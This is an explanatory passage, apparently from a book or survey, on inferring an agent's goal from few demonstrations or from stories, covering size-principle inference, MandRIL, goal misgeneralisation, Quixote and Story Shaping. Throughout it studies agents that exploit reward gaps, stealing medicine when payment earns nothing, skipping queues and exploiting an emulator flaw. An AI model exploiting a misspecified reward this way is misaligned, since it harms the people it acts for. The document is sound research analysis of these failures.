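Bayesian inference gives a more precise account of what a single example can establish. Treat each candidate goal as a set of acceptable routes, and suppose the demonstrator picks a route at random from the set. If the set contains |h| routes, the probability that she picks the one in the recording is 1/|h|. After n independent demonstrations that all fit the goal h, its posterior probability is proportional to

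P(h) / |h|ⁿ

where P(h) is its prior probability. Narrow goals therefore gain more than broad ones from every example that fits both. Cognitive psychologists call this the size principle, and they have used it to explain how people generalise from a handful of examples.

The errand has three routes: buying in turn, jumping the queue and paying, and stealing. Here are three candidate goals, equally likely at first:

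| Candidate goal | Acceptable routes | Before | After one purchase | After three purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the medicine home by any means | 3 | 33% | 18% | 3% |
| Bring it home and pay for it | 2 | 33% | 27% | 11% |
| Bring it home, pay, and wait in turn | 1 | 33% | 55% | 86% |

To judge whether a route is acceptable, the agent adds up the probabilities of the goals that allow it. The probability that theft is acceptable is 18% after one purchase and 3% after three. For queue-jumping, it falls from 45% to 14%. All three goals fit every recording perfectly, but three purchases in a row would be a coincidence if theft were acceptable.

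Varied demonstrations have the opposite effect. If the demonstrator jumps the queue on one of the three errands, that rules out the narrowest goal. The probability that theft is acceptable is then 23%, much higher than after three identical purchases.

The maximum entropy model also favours narrow goals. If every acceptable route has the same return and every other route has a return of minus infinity, the model gives each acceptable route a probability of 1/|h|.

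The size principle depends on how the example came about. Suppose the agent bought the medicine while exploring, and its owner said "that's fine". The owner would have said so under all three goals, so the approval carries no information about theft. The number of routes depends on how the designer describes the task. If the designer lists ten different ways to steal, the broadest goal has 12 acceptable routes, and its probability after one purchase falls from 18% to 5%, even though the demonstrator did the same thing.

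As in Bayesian IRL, the prior matters a lot after a single example. If the agent starts with probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%, one purchase lowers the probability that theft is acceptable from 1% to about 0.4%, so most of the agent's confidence that theft is unacceptable comes from the prior. The designer therefore needs a source for a sensible prior.

### Learning the prior from other tasks

One source is demonstrations of related tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use them to find good starting weights for a neural network that computes rewards. Their method, MandRIL, works as follows:

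1. Take a training task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Start from the current weights and improve them with a gradient step of maximum entropy IRL on the first group.
3. Measure how well the resulting reward explains the second group.
4. Change the starting weights so that the result of step 3 would have been better, and repeat with other tasks.

On a new task, the agent starts from these weights and takes a small number of gradient steps on the few demonstrations it has. These steps can't move the weights far, so the starting point acts as a prior.

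In the errand example, whether the agent steals or buys after learning from one recorded purchase depends on where w starts. The gradient for w is −0.881 at w = 0 and −0.119 at w = −4. An agent that starts at 0 and takes one step of size 1 ends at −0.88, where stealing still earns more than buying. An agent that starts at −4, because shoppers on other errands minded theft, ends at about −4.12 and buys.

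Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL in simulated houses, where the agent had to walk to an object, or pick one up and carry it to another place. It trained on 1,004 tasks and then got five demonstrations of each new one. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Walking, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Walking, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
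| Maximum entropy IRL, random start | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, start trained to fit all tasks on average | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| MandRIL before any demonstrations | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

The prior added 8 to 10 percentage points on the harder task and very little on the easier one. Ordinary training on the same earlier tasks did worse than starting from random weights, so experience of other tasks doesn't automatically produce a good prior. MandRIL's starting weights perform poorly until the agent adapts them, because training optimises their performance after the update. In a separate navigation test, a reward learned from scratch performed as well as one learned with the prior once it had 20 or more demonstrations.

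The method assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. If none of the training errands offered a chance to steal, the starting weights contain no useful information about theft.

### Giving the demonstration to the policy

A prior can also be encoded in a policy that takes a demonstration as one of its inputs. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained such a policy on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The policy received the first demonstration and a state from the second, and learned to predict the demonstrator's action in that state without inferring a reward. The tasks were to stack blocks into specified towers with a robot arm, from different starting positions. After training, the policy received one demonstration of an unfamiliar arrangement and had to build it from a new starting position.

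The network learns which details matter from pairs of demonstrations of the same task. In two recordings of the same stacking task, the blocks start in different places but end up in the same towers. Pairs of shopping errands could work the same way. If one shopper walks on the left and pays in coins while the other walks on the right and pays by card, the network would learn to ignore the side of the street and the method of payment, but not the payment itself, since both shoppers pay.

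Duan and colleagues first present demonstrations as a way to communicate essentially any manipulation task unambiguously, but in their conclusion they say that one demonstration may not be enough to determine the objective.

Later systems use the same idea with larger models. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines in-context learning as changing a robot's behaviour through demonstrations, corrections or other evidence while the parameters of its neural network stay fixed. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) describes several of these systems. The In-Context Robot Transformer treats a robot's observations and actions as a sequence and predicts what comes next, as a language model does with text. Instant Policy infers actions from a few demonstrations using graph diffusion, and Behavior Prompting Policy uses a single demonstration to specify the behaviour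 of a fixed policy. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* adds contact forces to the demonstration, because positions and images alone don't show how hard to press.

A demonstration in the input doesn't always help. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which one demonstration did not improve overall performance when a language model controlled the robot directly. It also cites evidence that language models pick up the format and range of possible answers from examples in a prompt more than the exact relation between question and answer. The paper's own agent makes tens to hundreds of decisions per task, so it has to choose which part of the demonstration to look at and when.

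As a basic test of whether a robot uses its demonstration, Huang and colleagues propose changing only the part that defines the task and checking that the behaviour changes appropriately. They also point out that a robot can put an object in the right place and still fail because it didn't hold the object by the handle, as the task required.

*ICLR* (2026), a paper on in-context imitation with visual reasoning, criticises the usual practice of giving the model only states and actions, because the same actions may fit several objectives in a cluttered scene.

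### Pretrained models that propose the goal

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about why people do things, so they can supply candidate goals themselves. Given the recording from the pharmacy, a language model would probably suggest that the shopper wanted medicine and thought she should pay for it, and would be much less likely to suggest that she enjoys queues. In GRACE (2025), by Silvia Sapora and colleagues, a language model writes candidate reward functions as short programs, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises those that best account for the expert's trajectories. A designer can read the resulting program. In tests on a grid world and on smartphone tasks, the method learned accurate rewards that led to good policies.

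Readable code makes a missing term easier to notice, but it doesn't show how large a penalty should be. One recorded purchase provides little evidence for choosing between w = −4 and w = −8, so a language model's choice depends on its training data, which may not resemble this shopper.

The same approach can teach a language model how a particular person writes. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues do this with fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), first fine-tunes the model on the examples and then has it answer the same prompts. Over several rounds, as in self-play fine-tuning, it trains the model to prefer the person's text to its own attempts. Attempts from earlier rounds stay in the data as examples to avoid. Seven demonstrations with ten attempts each yield 70 comparisons per round, but the preferred text in every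 comparison is one of the same seven.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, news articles and blog posts, and in a study with 16 participants. Its win rate was on average 19 percentage points higher than when the examples were put in the prompt or used for supervised fine-tuning or other self-play methods. So few examples are enough because the model can already write a competent email and only has to learn how this person's emails differ. But if all seven emails happen to be about meetings, the model may learn to write about meetings.

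In PROSE (2025), by Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, a language model infers a writer's preferences and describes them in words. It revises the description by comparing its own drafts with the writer's text, and checks each preference against several samples so that a habit found in only one email can be dropped. Combining these descriptions with examples in the prompt worked up to 9% better than using the examples alone.

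### Copying a correlate instead of the cause

A learner can fit every demonstration and still base its actions on the wrong thing. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine call this causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A learner that can see the light learns to brake when it is on, because the light predicts the recorded braking very well. When the learner drives, the light stays off until the learner brakes, so it fails to brake for pedestrians. If the dashboard is hidden, the learner has to learn from the road and drives better, despite having less information.

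The agent's own previous action can be just as misleading. In the shop with the long queue, buying takes nine steps, five of which are waiting. After a wait, the demonstrator's next action was another wait four times out of five. She waits because there are people ahead of her, but the agent has to work out how many from a camera image, while its last action is available as a single exact number. If it relies on its last action, it will join the queue and wait forever.

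More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because they contain the same correlation. De Haan and colleagues train a single policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, where each subset is a guess about the true causes. They then find the right subset by running the policy and observing the reward, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the guesses disagree.

### Pursuing a goal that only coincided with the right one

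An agent can also act competently in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent had learned from a correct reward, so the error came from the coin always being at the end during training.

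Rohin Shah and colleagues describe a case closer to demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and lost points.

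Inverse reinforcement learning can make the same mistake. Suppose that in the original pharmacy, anyone who stands in line has to pay before the pharmacist hands over the medicine, while a thief takes it from a shelf. Standing in line and paying always occur together. With a reward of +4 for standing in line, buying scores 9 and stealing scores 7. With the true penalty of −4 for theft, they score 5 and 3. Buying scores 2 more than stealing in both cases, so the two rewards predict the same behaviour, and no number of recordings from this shop can show which is correct.

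Now the pharmacy replaces the pharmacist with a self-service counter. An agent with the wrong reward can stand in line, take the medicine and leave without paying. This takes four steps and earns 10 under that reward, one more than buying the medicine, so the agent steals it. The same behaviour earns 2 under the true reward.

The size principle doesn't help here either, because it can only compare goals that someone has listed and that allow different numbers of routes. The agent needs a recording from a shop where people can stand in line without paying, such as the one with the self-service counter.

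### When one demonstration is enough

Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, using a single recording of a human player. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), they report that the agent scored 74,500, which was higher than any previously published result and slightly higher than the human player's score.

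Their agent practises from saved states of the recorded game, beginning near the end, where it needs only a few correct actions to reach the next reward. Once it matches or beats the player's score from that point in at least a fifth of its attempts, the starting point moves a little earlier. This repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. An agent that explored at random from the start would almost never find the long sequence of actions that leads to the first rewards.

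This works because the agent plays the same game that the human played and the game's score supplies the reward, so the recording doesn't have to reveal the goal. The method also needs a simulator that can return to any saved state, and a real pharmacy can't be reset that way.

The agent doesn't have to respect the player's intentions either. Salimans and Chen note that it exploited a flaw in the emulator to make a key reappear. The same thing would happen in the errand if the designer supplied the recorded purchase along with the original reward, which has no penalty for theft. When the starting point moved back to before the payment, the agent would learn to skip paying and earn 6 points instead of 5. When the starting point moved back to before the wait, the agent would skip the queue as well and earn 7.

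## Building a reward from many stories

That agent had a recorded purchase to practise from, but its reward still had no term for paying. Quixote, which Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison presented in 2016, changes the reward. It takes a collection of stories about a task, identifies the events in them and their order, and rewards the agent for making those events happen. The designer doesn't have to think of theft in advance, because people who describe a trip to the pharmacy tend to mention paying, and so the agent is rewarded for it.

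### From sentences to a plot graph

Quixote prepares its stories with Scheherazade, a program that Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012) introduced in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*. Scheherazade starts with no knowledge of its topic and learns from short stories that people write on request. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, wrote 60 stories about bank robberies. They had to use simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns, and to name the robber John and the teller Sally. In a typical story, John shows Sally a gun, takes the money and leaves. Sally then calls the police, who arrest him.

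Dull stories are useful here because they describe what usually happens. Riedl (2016) explains in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that a newspaper report of a robbery contains mostly what made that robbery unusual, so a program that read only newspapers would never learn what most robberies have in common.

The program processes the stories in two stages:

1. It groups sentences with similar meanings. "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pointed a gun at Sally" could form one group. Each group counts as an event, and the program discards sentences that fit no group.
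2. It compares every pair of events across the stories. If one has to come before the other, it records a precedence relation. If the two never occur in the same story, it records a mutual exclusion. It can also mark events as optional.

The result is a plot graph, which for the errand would place paying before taking the medicine. If some shoppers paid in coins and others by card, the graph would mark those two events as mutually exclusive. Purdy and Riedl (2016) use such graphs in *Reading Between the Lines* to draw inferences from stories.

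A plot graph also permits stories that nobody told. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that writes new stories by choosing sequences of events that the graph allows. In a large evaluation, the system's stories were comparable in quality to simple stories written by untrained people.

Harrison and colleagues call each permitted sequence a plot. The 60 robbery stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations in the order of the same events. Numbers this large arise quickly when events have no fixed order. Eight such events can occur in 40,320 different orders.

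### Matching events to actions

Quixote then has to find the event correspondence. Each action in the agent's environment has a label in ordinary language, such as "Sally presses the alarm". Quixote represents each word by a word vector, a list of numbers that another program has learned from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. It adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence or label, and scores how well an event E fits an action A by

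sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A)

The sum runs over the n sentences e in the event's group. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An event matches an action if their score is above a threshold. One event can match several actions, and Quixote deletes events that match none.

This is a crude measure of meaning. Adding word vectors discards word order, so "John gives Sally the money" and "Sally gives John the money" have the same vector. Opposites can also score as similar, since people use them in similar sentences. When Harrison and colleagues tried this kind of matching in Pharmacy World, "go to pharmacy" matched both going inside the pharmacy and going outside it.

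### Rewarding progress through the plot

Quixote arranges the remaining plots in a trajectory tree, in which each path from root to leaf is one acceptable order of events. It adds one plot at a time, following the existing branches as far as they match and starting a new branch where they stop. Suppose ten people describe the errand and six of them mention the line. The tree then has two branches:

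```
walk to the pharmacy
 ├── wait in line → pay → take the medicine → go home
 └── pay → take the medicine → go home
```

The agent begins at the root of the tree. When it performs an action that matches one of the next events, it earns a reward and moves to that event. In Pharmacy World, the reward is 10 times the share of stories that contain the event, and any other action earns −1.

With these rewards in place of the errand's original ones, waiting and buying earns 10 + 6 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 46, and jumping the queue and paying earns 40. Stealing earns 10 for walking to the pharmacy, −1 for taking the medicine, because that isn't one of the next events, and −1 for going home, for a total of 8.

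The agent's place in the tree is part of its state, alongside its location and what it is carrying. Without this, the agent could collect the same reward repeatedly. If every entry to the pharmacy earned 10 and every exit lost 1, six trips in and out would earn 54, more than the whole errand earns, and the agent would have no reason to stop at six. With the tree, the next events after the first entry are waiting and paying, so a second entry loses a point.

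Potential shaping would also prevent this loop, but it preserves the best policy, and Quixote has to change the best policy from stealing to buying.

Keeping track of the plot also lets the agent learn behaviour that depends on events from much earlier. But it makes the problem larger, because the agent has to learn what to do in each situation separately for each place in the tree. Harrison and colleagues accept the longer training because it should only have to happen once per environment.

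The agent uses Q-learning to learn the steps between events. A storyteller writes "went to the bank", but the agent needs a series of moves across a grid. It loses a point for every move, so it learns a short route. It also learns which branch to follow. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains the examples, but Quixote treats them as the boundaries of acceptable behaviour, within which the agent can do whatever earns the most reward.

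### Pharmacy World

For the full Pharmacy World, Harrison and colleagues wrote 213 stories by hand, which gave a tree of 827 nodes. *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016), a workshop paper by Harrison and Riedl, adds that the researchers drew a single plot graph with 13 events, none of them a theft, and generated all 213 stories from it. They also matched events to actions by hand. The experiment therefore tests the tree and the reward under ideal conditions, with no errors from storytellers or word vectors.

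After 200,000 training episodes, the agent goes to the clinic for a prescription, then to the bank for money, then to the pharmacy for the strong drugs. If the examination at the clinic fails, the agent still goes to the bank, then tries the doctor's office. If that examination fails too, the agent buys the weak drugs, which need no prescription. All three routes appear in the tree, and the agent never steals.

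Harrison and colleagues then asked 83 people to watch pairs of replays and say which agent acted more like a human. Quixote's opponent was one of two agents. The baseline earned a reward only for coming home with drugs. The human-derived agent followed what most of three human players had done in the same situation. The participants made 199 judgements:

| Opponent | Examinations | Quixote more humanlike | Opponent more humanlike | Equal |
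|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First succeeds | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Baseline | First fails | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Baseline | Both fail | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| Human-derived | First succeeds | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| Human-derived | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human-derived | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Quixote beat the baseline 74 to 20, with 14 ties, but lost to the human-derived agent 42 to 14, with 35 ties. Harrison and colleagues attribute the losses to the order of the errands. When an examination failed, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before they did anything else, while Quixote stopped at the bank on the way. The stories permitted both orders, and Quixote took the more efficient one because each step carried a penalty.

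The judgements are rather noisy. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote and the human-derived agent behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 judgements favoured one of them. Another limitation is that participants judged resemblance to a human, so the study doesn't measure how acceptable they found the behaviour. For example, an honest shopper who visits the bank at an odd moment loses points.

### Why a missing event leads to theft

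Real storytellers leave out events, and automatic matching misses some. To test how much these gaps matter, Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the Pharmacy World tree and retrained the agent each time. The agent still behaved acceptably unless the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs. In those three cases, it stole.

In each of those cases the environment offers another way to get the same thing. An honest agent must ask for the item before buying or withdrawing it, which takes two steps. A thief picks it up in one. If the event appears in every story and so earns the full 10, the rewards for getting the item are:

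| | Ask, then buy | Pick it up without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase is in the tree | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 |
| Purchase is missing | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 |

When the tree includes the purchase, buying scores 10 points more than stealing. An agent that steals also loses the rewards for all later events, because it can't reach them in the tree without making the purchase. If the purchase is missing from the tree, stealing scores one point more than buying, and the agent can still move on to the next event and collect its reward. Other omissions do less harm because the agent has no alternative to the missing event. For example, it can't buy drugs without entering the pharmacy, so it enters even if that earns nothing.

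Without "pay" in the tree for the errand, an agent that walks to the pharmacy, waits in line, takes the medicine and goes home earns 10 + 6 + 10 + 10 = 36. Paying would add a step and reduce the total to 35, so the agent waits in line but leaves without paying.

An event can also be present but earn too little. Weighting by frequency assumes that more important events appear in more stories, but Riedl observes that people leave out what everybody knows. Suppose every storyteller mentions waiting in line but only one in 20 mentions paying. Paying then earns 0.5 points, and the other 19 stories give the tree a branch in which the shopper waits, takes the medicine and goes home. The agent still pays, because paying scores half a point more than stealing. If it first has to get out its wallet, and that step subtracts 1 point, stealing scores higher.

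Matching an event to too many actions causes a similar problem. In another test, the event "buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the drugs and picking them up. Either action advanced the plot, but purchasing took an extra step. Harrison and colleagues found that the agent stole the drugs unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for that step, and they suggest weighting each reward by the confidence of the match.

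This works only if the base reward is large enough. Suppose purchasing has a similarity of 0.9 and picking up has 0.7. With a base reward of 10, purchasing earns 9 − 1 = 8 and picking up earns 7, so the agent buys. With a base reward of 2, purchasing earns 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 and picking up earns 1.4, so the agent steals.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that designers must tune the rewards precisely wherever an action has a socially unacceptable alternative. This is a serious limitation because designers then have to know which shortcuts exist, and the stories were supposed to make that unnecessary.

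### Robbery World

Harrison and colleagues used the 60 crowdsourced stories in Robbery World, where one policy controls John, Sally and the police. Each action that advances the plot earns 2 multiplied by its similarity to the event, and every other action earns −1. They first matched events to actions by hand, and the characters acted out one of the plots in the tree. They then used automatic matching with three thresholds:

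| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 |

A stricter threshold deletes more events, and plots that differed only in those events become identical. This keeps the tree small enough to train on but loses parts of the story.

At 0.8, the police never appear, because none of their actions matched an event. At 0.7, the robbery is close to the hand-matched version. Quixote found no match for Sally taking money from the register or for the police arriving, but both still happen, presumably because Sally must take the money before she can hand it over and the police must arrive before they can arrest anyone. So reinforcement learning can restore an omitted event when a later one depends on it.

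With the match threshold at 0.6, John earns rewards for many different events by showing Sally his gun. No action in Robbery World reasonably corresponds to the story event "John sees Sally", but a label only has to score above the threshold to count as a match. Any match earns at least 1.2, while an unmatched action receives −1. The tree prevents the agent from collecting the same event's reward twice, but one action can still stand in for a whole series of events.

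Harrison and colleagues call a policy consistent if the events it completes form one of the plots used for training. Every policy trained with Quixote met this test, including the one at 0.6, which they admit most people would probably find unnatural. The test is weak because the matching also determines which plots remain. At 0.8, a policy only had to agree with one of three short plots, none of which involved the police.

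### Do stories carry a culture's values?

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison hypothesise more broadly that a system that can read and understand stories can learn a culture's tacit values. Riedl's goal, which he calls machine enculturation, is to instil norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers. Since nobody can list all these values by hand, he proposes learning them from the many stories every culture has already produced. Even in stories meant as entertainment, protagonists act on their culture's values, whether they are eating in a restaurant or saving the world.

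The hypothesis has some support, since an agent rewarded for the waiting and paying in ordinary stories behaves better than one rewarded only for the result. But the experiments test only a small part of it. In Pharmacy World, the agent was honest because the researchers had drawn a plot graph with only honest ways to get drugs. The experiment showed that the reward could preserve a value the researchers had put in by hand.

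Georgia Tech's press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes Quixote as learning that it earns rewards for acting like a protagonist, and not like an antagonist. The published procedure does not distinguish the two, since it rewards any event that advances the plot. The experiment with stories from the public used Robbery World, where John carries out an armed robbery because the stories are about one. The agent learned how people expect a robbery to go, much as Abbeel and Ng's simulated car learned to hit other cars from a driver who did so on purpose.

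In a comment quoted in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl says that Quixote has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories. In the errand, the agent avoids stealing only because it would lose the rewards for the rest of the plot, so a long enough wait can make stealing the better option.

Suppose nobody can jump the queue. Only the first wait advances the plot, so each extra wait costs a point, and buying after n extra waits earns 46 − n. An agent that waits once and then steals earns 10 + 6 − 1 − 1 = 14. The shop with the long queue requires four extra waits, so buying earns 42 and the agent buys. With more than 32 extra waits, stealing earns more and the agent steals. If the pharmacist never comes back, stealing is the only way to finish the task.

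Riedl and Harrison acknowledge this kind of failure. In a passage quoted in Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, they write that a reward learned from stories will push an agent to act as much like a human as possible, but that it remains possible that "extreme circumstances will result in psychotic-appearing behavior." Pharmacy World largely excludes such circumstances. Harrison and Riedl say they included the weak drugs because an agent without a prescription could otherwise finish only by stealing. They also see it as an advantage that the agent can depart from the plot in extreme situations. That may well help when the plot no longer makes sense, but the agent departs from it whenever doing so earns more reward, whether or not a person would approve.

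The hypothesis also depends on which stories the system reads. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told Vice that choosing them is a political question and that some filtering is unavoidable. Riedl disliked curation because it makes the curator the judge of what is right. He preferred to include everything a culture has produced, from fables to science fiction, and let the system find the average behaviour. He told Science Friday that stories about antiheroes wouldn't be a problem because they are a small minority and machine learning picks up the most common patterns.

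This is in tension with Riedl's own point that stories worth telling tend to be about exceptions. Newspapers report pharmacy robberies and have little reason to report purchases, so the most frequent events in their pharmacy stories could well be crimes. As possible remedies, Riedl mentions that readers can infer from a surprising event that the opposite is normal, and that many children's books describe ordinary situations such as a visit to the doctor. But Quixote has no step for inferring a norm from an exception, and its experiments used only stories written for them.

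Riedl was more modest about the system's practical use. He told WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that AI systems could not yet truly understand novels and films. According to Georgia Tech, he considered Quixote best suited to robots that have a limited purpose but need to interact with people, and "a primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning. For a robot that only fetches medicine, a few dozen ordinary stories about pharmacies may be more useful than many novels. However, someone has to collect those stories for every new task, whereas Story Shaping requires writing only one story.

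## Building a reward from a single story

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) keeps the task's own reward and adds to it. A designer supplies one story about how the task should go, and the agent earns extra reward whenever something in the story becomes true in its own world. This extra reward is intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it itself. Harrison and colleagues could weight each event by the share of stories that contained it, but that isn't possible with a single story, so every event earns the same reward.

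### From sentences to triples

Before training, a program turns the story into a knowledge graph, a collection of facts of the form (subject, relation, object). It uses semantic role labelling, which finds the verb in a sentence and works out who did what to what, and where. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, DRINK, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). DRINK is a category from VerbAtlas, a database that groups verbs by meaning.

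Peng and colleagues store an action as a fact about the world, partly because the program often doesn't know what the action changes. The verb stands in for the effects, so after someone drinks a coffee, the program records the coffee as drunk. Other actions, such as destroying an object, leave nothing to state a fact about.

The experiments use text games, in which the agent reads a description of its surroundings and types short commands. The agent builds a second graph while it plays. A small language model answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" about each new description. The answers become triples in the graph, and the agent's actions add more.

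The one-sentence story about the pharmacy gives roughly four triples:

| Triple | Buying | Stealing |
|---|---|---|
| (you, go, pharmacy) | match | match |
| (you, wait, line) | match | no match |
| (you, pay for, medicine) | match | no match |
| (you, take, medicine) | match | match |

### The reward for a match

At each step t, the agent receives

r′ₜ = rₜ + α · rₜˢ + β · rₜᵉ

- rₜ is the game's own reward.
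- rₜˢ is the story reward. It equals n × ρ, where n is the number of triples that the agent has just added to its graph and that also appear in the story's graph, and ρ is a positive number.
- rₜᵉ is an exploration reward for recording facts about the world that the agent has never recorded before. An agent that sees more of the world is more likely to come across the things in the story.
- α and β are scaling factors that the designer sets.

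Only new triples count, so the agent gets no reward for a second coffee. Matches must also be exact, which is feasible here because both graphs come from text.

### How much a match has to be worth

If we leave out exploration and write m for α × ρ, the reward for one match, then buying earns 5 + 4m in the errand and stealing earns 7 + 2m. Both routes include going to the pharmacy and taking the medicine, but only buying also matches "waited" and "paid". For buying to earn more, those two matches must outweigh its two extra steps, so m must be greater than 1. In the shop with the long queue, buying takes six extra steps, so m must be greater than 3.

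Even that isn't enough if the agent can wait once, which adds the triple about waiting to its graph, and then take the medicine without paying. In the long-queue shop, the totals are:

| Reward for one match | Buy | Steal at once | Wait once, then steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | 25 | 19 | 24 |

The weight now has to exceed 5. The sentence about the pharmacy doesn't supply this number, so the designer has to choose it, and a designer who has only seen the first shop could reasonably choose 2. Peng and colleagues don't give the values of α, β or ρ that they used.

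A very large weight isn't safe either, because it applies to every match. If the storyteller had mentioned that the shopper put on a blue coat, which takes one step, any weight above 1 would make the agent put one on too. Any weight above 1 also makes the agent pay again for medicine that a clinic has already paid for. So every weight that prevents theft in the first shop also causes both mistakes. The designer could give each triple its own weight, but that is close to writing the reward by hand.

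### What the graph leaves out

Peng and colleagues deliberately leave the set of triples unordered. A story can skip steps or include impossible ones, so an agent that had to follow the story's sequence could get stuck. With an unordered set, the agent collects whatever matches it can and learns by trial and error which events must come before others.

This works when the environment enforces the order that matters. If the pharmacist hands over the medicine only after payment, the agent pays first. But suppose the story is "She asked the pharmacist and then took the medicine", and the medicine is on an open shelf. An agent that takes the medicine and then asks earns the same reward, even though the purpose of asking is to get permission first.

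The graph also has no place for things the character avoids. It contains only positive facts, and the story reward is never negative, so adding "she would never steal" to the story wouldn't create a penalty for theft. Cui, Peng and Riedl (2024), in *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer in Open-Ended Text Worlds*, list four stories next to the events that earned their agents reward. One story is about a hoarder who collects useless objects, takes care to avoid a dungeon, and leaves through a swamp, "accidentally stepping on a bug". The rewarded events are taking the beer keg, the bar stools, the wine and the herbs, and hitting the bug. The accident became a goal and the precaution disappeared. (The paper describes its rewards as hand-made in one place and as products of Story Shaping in another, so a person may have made this mistake.)

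### Three everyday games

Peng and colleagues first tested whether a story could make an agent follow ordinary routines. In *9:05*, a man wakes up and has to go to work. He can leave at once or get ready first, and the game doesn't reward getting ready. The story has him eat a Pop-Tart and take a shower before work. In Shopping, the agent must buy clothes, and the story adds getting a coupon and trying the clothes on. In See Doctor, it must get medicine, and the story includes hot water, a shower, a doctor and a prescription. For each game, they trained one agent with the story and one without it, then ran each 20 times:

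| Game | Agent | Games won | Average steps | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | With story | 100% | 16.30 | 3.90 of 4 |
| *9:05* | Without | 100% | 7.25 | 0.40 of 4 |
| Shopping | With story | 100% | 12.35 | 3.70 of 4 |
| Shopping | Without | 100% | 6.30 | 0.90 of 4 |
| See Doctor | With story | 95% | 19.15 | 6.70 of 8 |
| See Doctor | Without | 95% | 14.30 | 0.70 of 8 |

The stories changed the agents' behaviour without reducing their wins. These games have no penalty per step, but the discount factor of 0.9 made later wins worth less. If a win is worth 5 points in training, as it is in the tests, then at the start of the game a win on the seventh step is worth 2.7 points and one on the sixteenth is worth 1.0. The reward for matches made up for that loss.

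The commonsense score shows that the agents learned to do what was in their stories, but it is weak evidence of common sense in general. The main text of the paper defines the score as the total intrinsic reward, which is what the agent trained to maximise. An appendix describes a separate test score that gives 2 points for each of certain events. In *9:05*, the agent with the story completed 39 of a possible 40 events, and the other agent completed 4. But the scored events come from the same stories that the agents were trained on. Changing clothes is another sensible option in *9:05*, but it earns no points because the story leaves it out.

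Thirty people also compared transcripts of the two agents. The table gives the percentage who preferred each:

| Game | More common sense: with story / without / tie | Easier to understand: with story / without / tie |
|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 64 / 9 / 27 | 36 / 45 / 18 |
| Shopping | 67 / 8 / 25 | 42 / 33 / 25 |
| See Doctor | 54 / 23 / 23 | 46 / 38 / 15 |

Peng and colleagues report significant differences in common sense for the first two games. The difference for See Doctor wasn't significant, and neither was any difference in understanding. Some participants found the shorter transcripts easier to follow.

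The samples are very small. The reported percentages are consistent with 11 judgements for *9:05*, 12 for Shopping and 13 for See Doctor. If those counts are right, seven people favoured one side for *9:05*, one favoured the other and three were tied, which gives p ≈ 0.07 on an exact two-sided sign test. The same test gives p ≈ 0.04 for Shopping, where the paper reports p < 0.01. The direction of the results is plausible, but a few different answers could have changed the conclusion.

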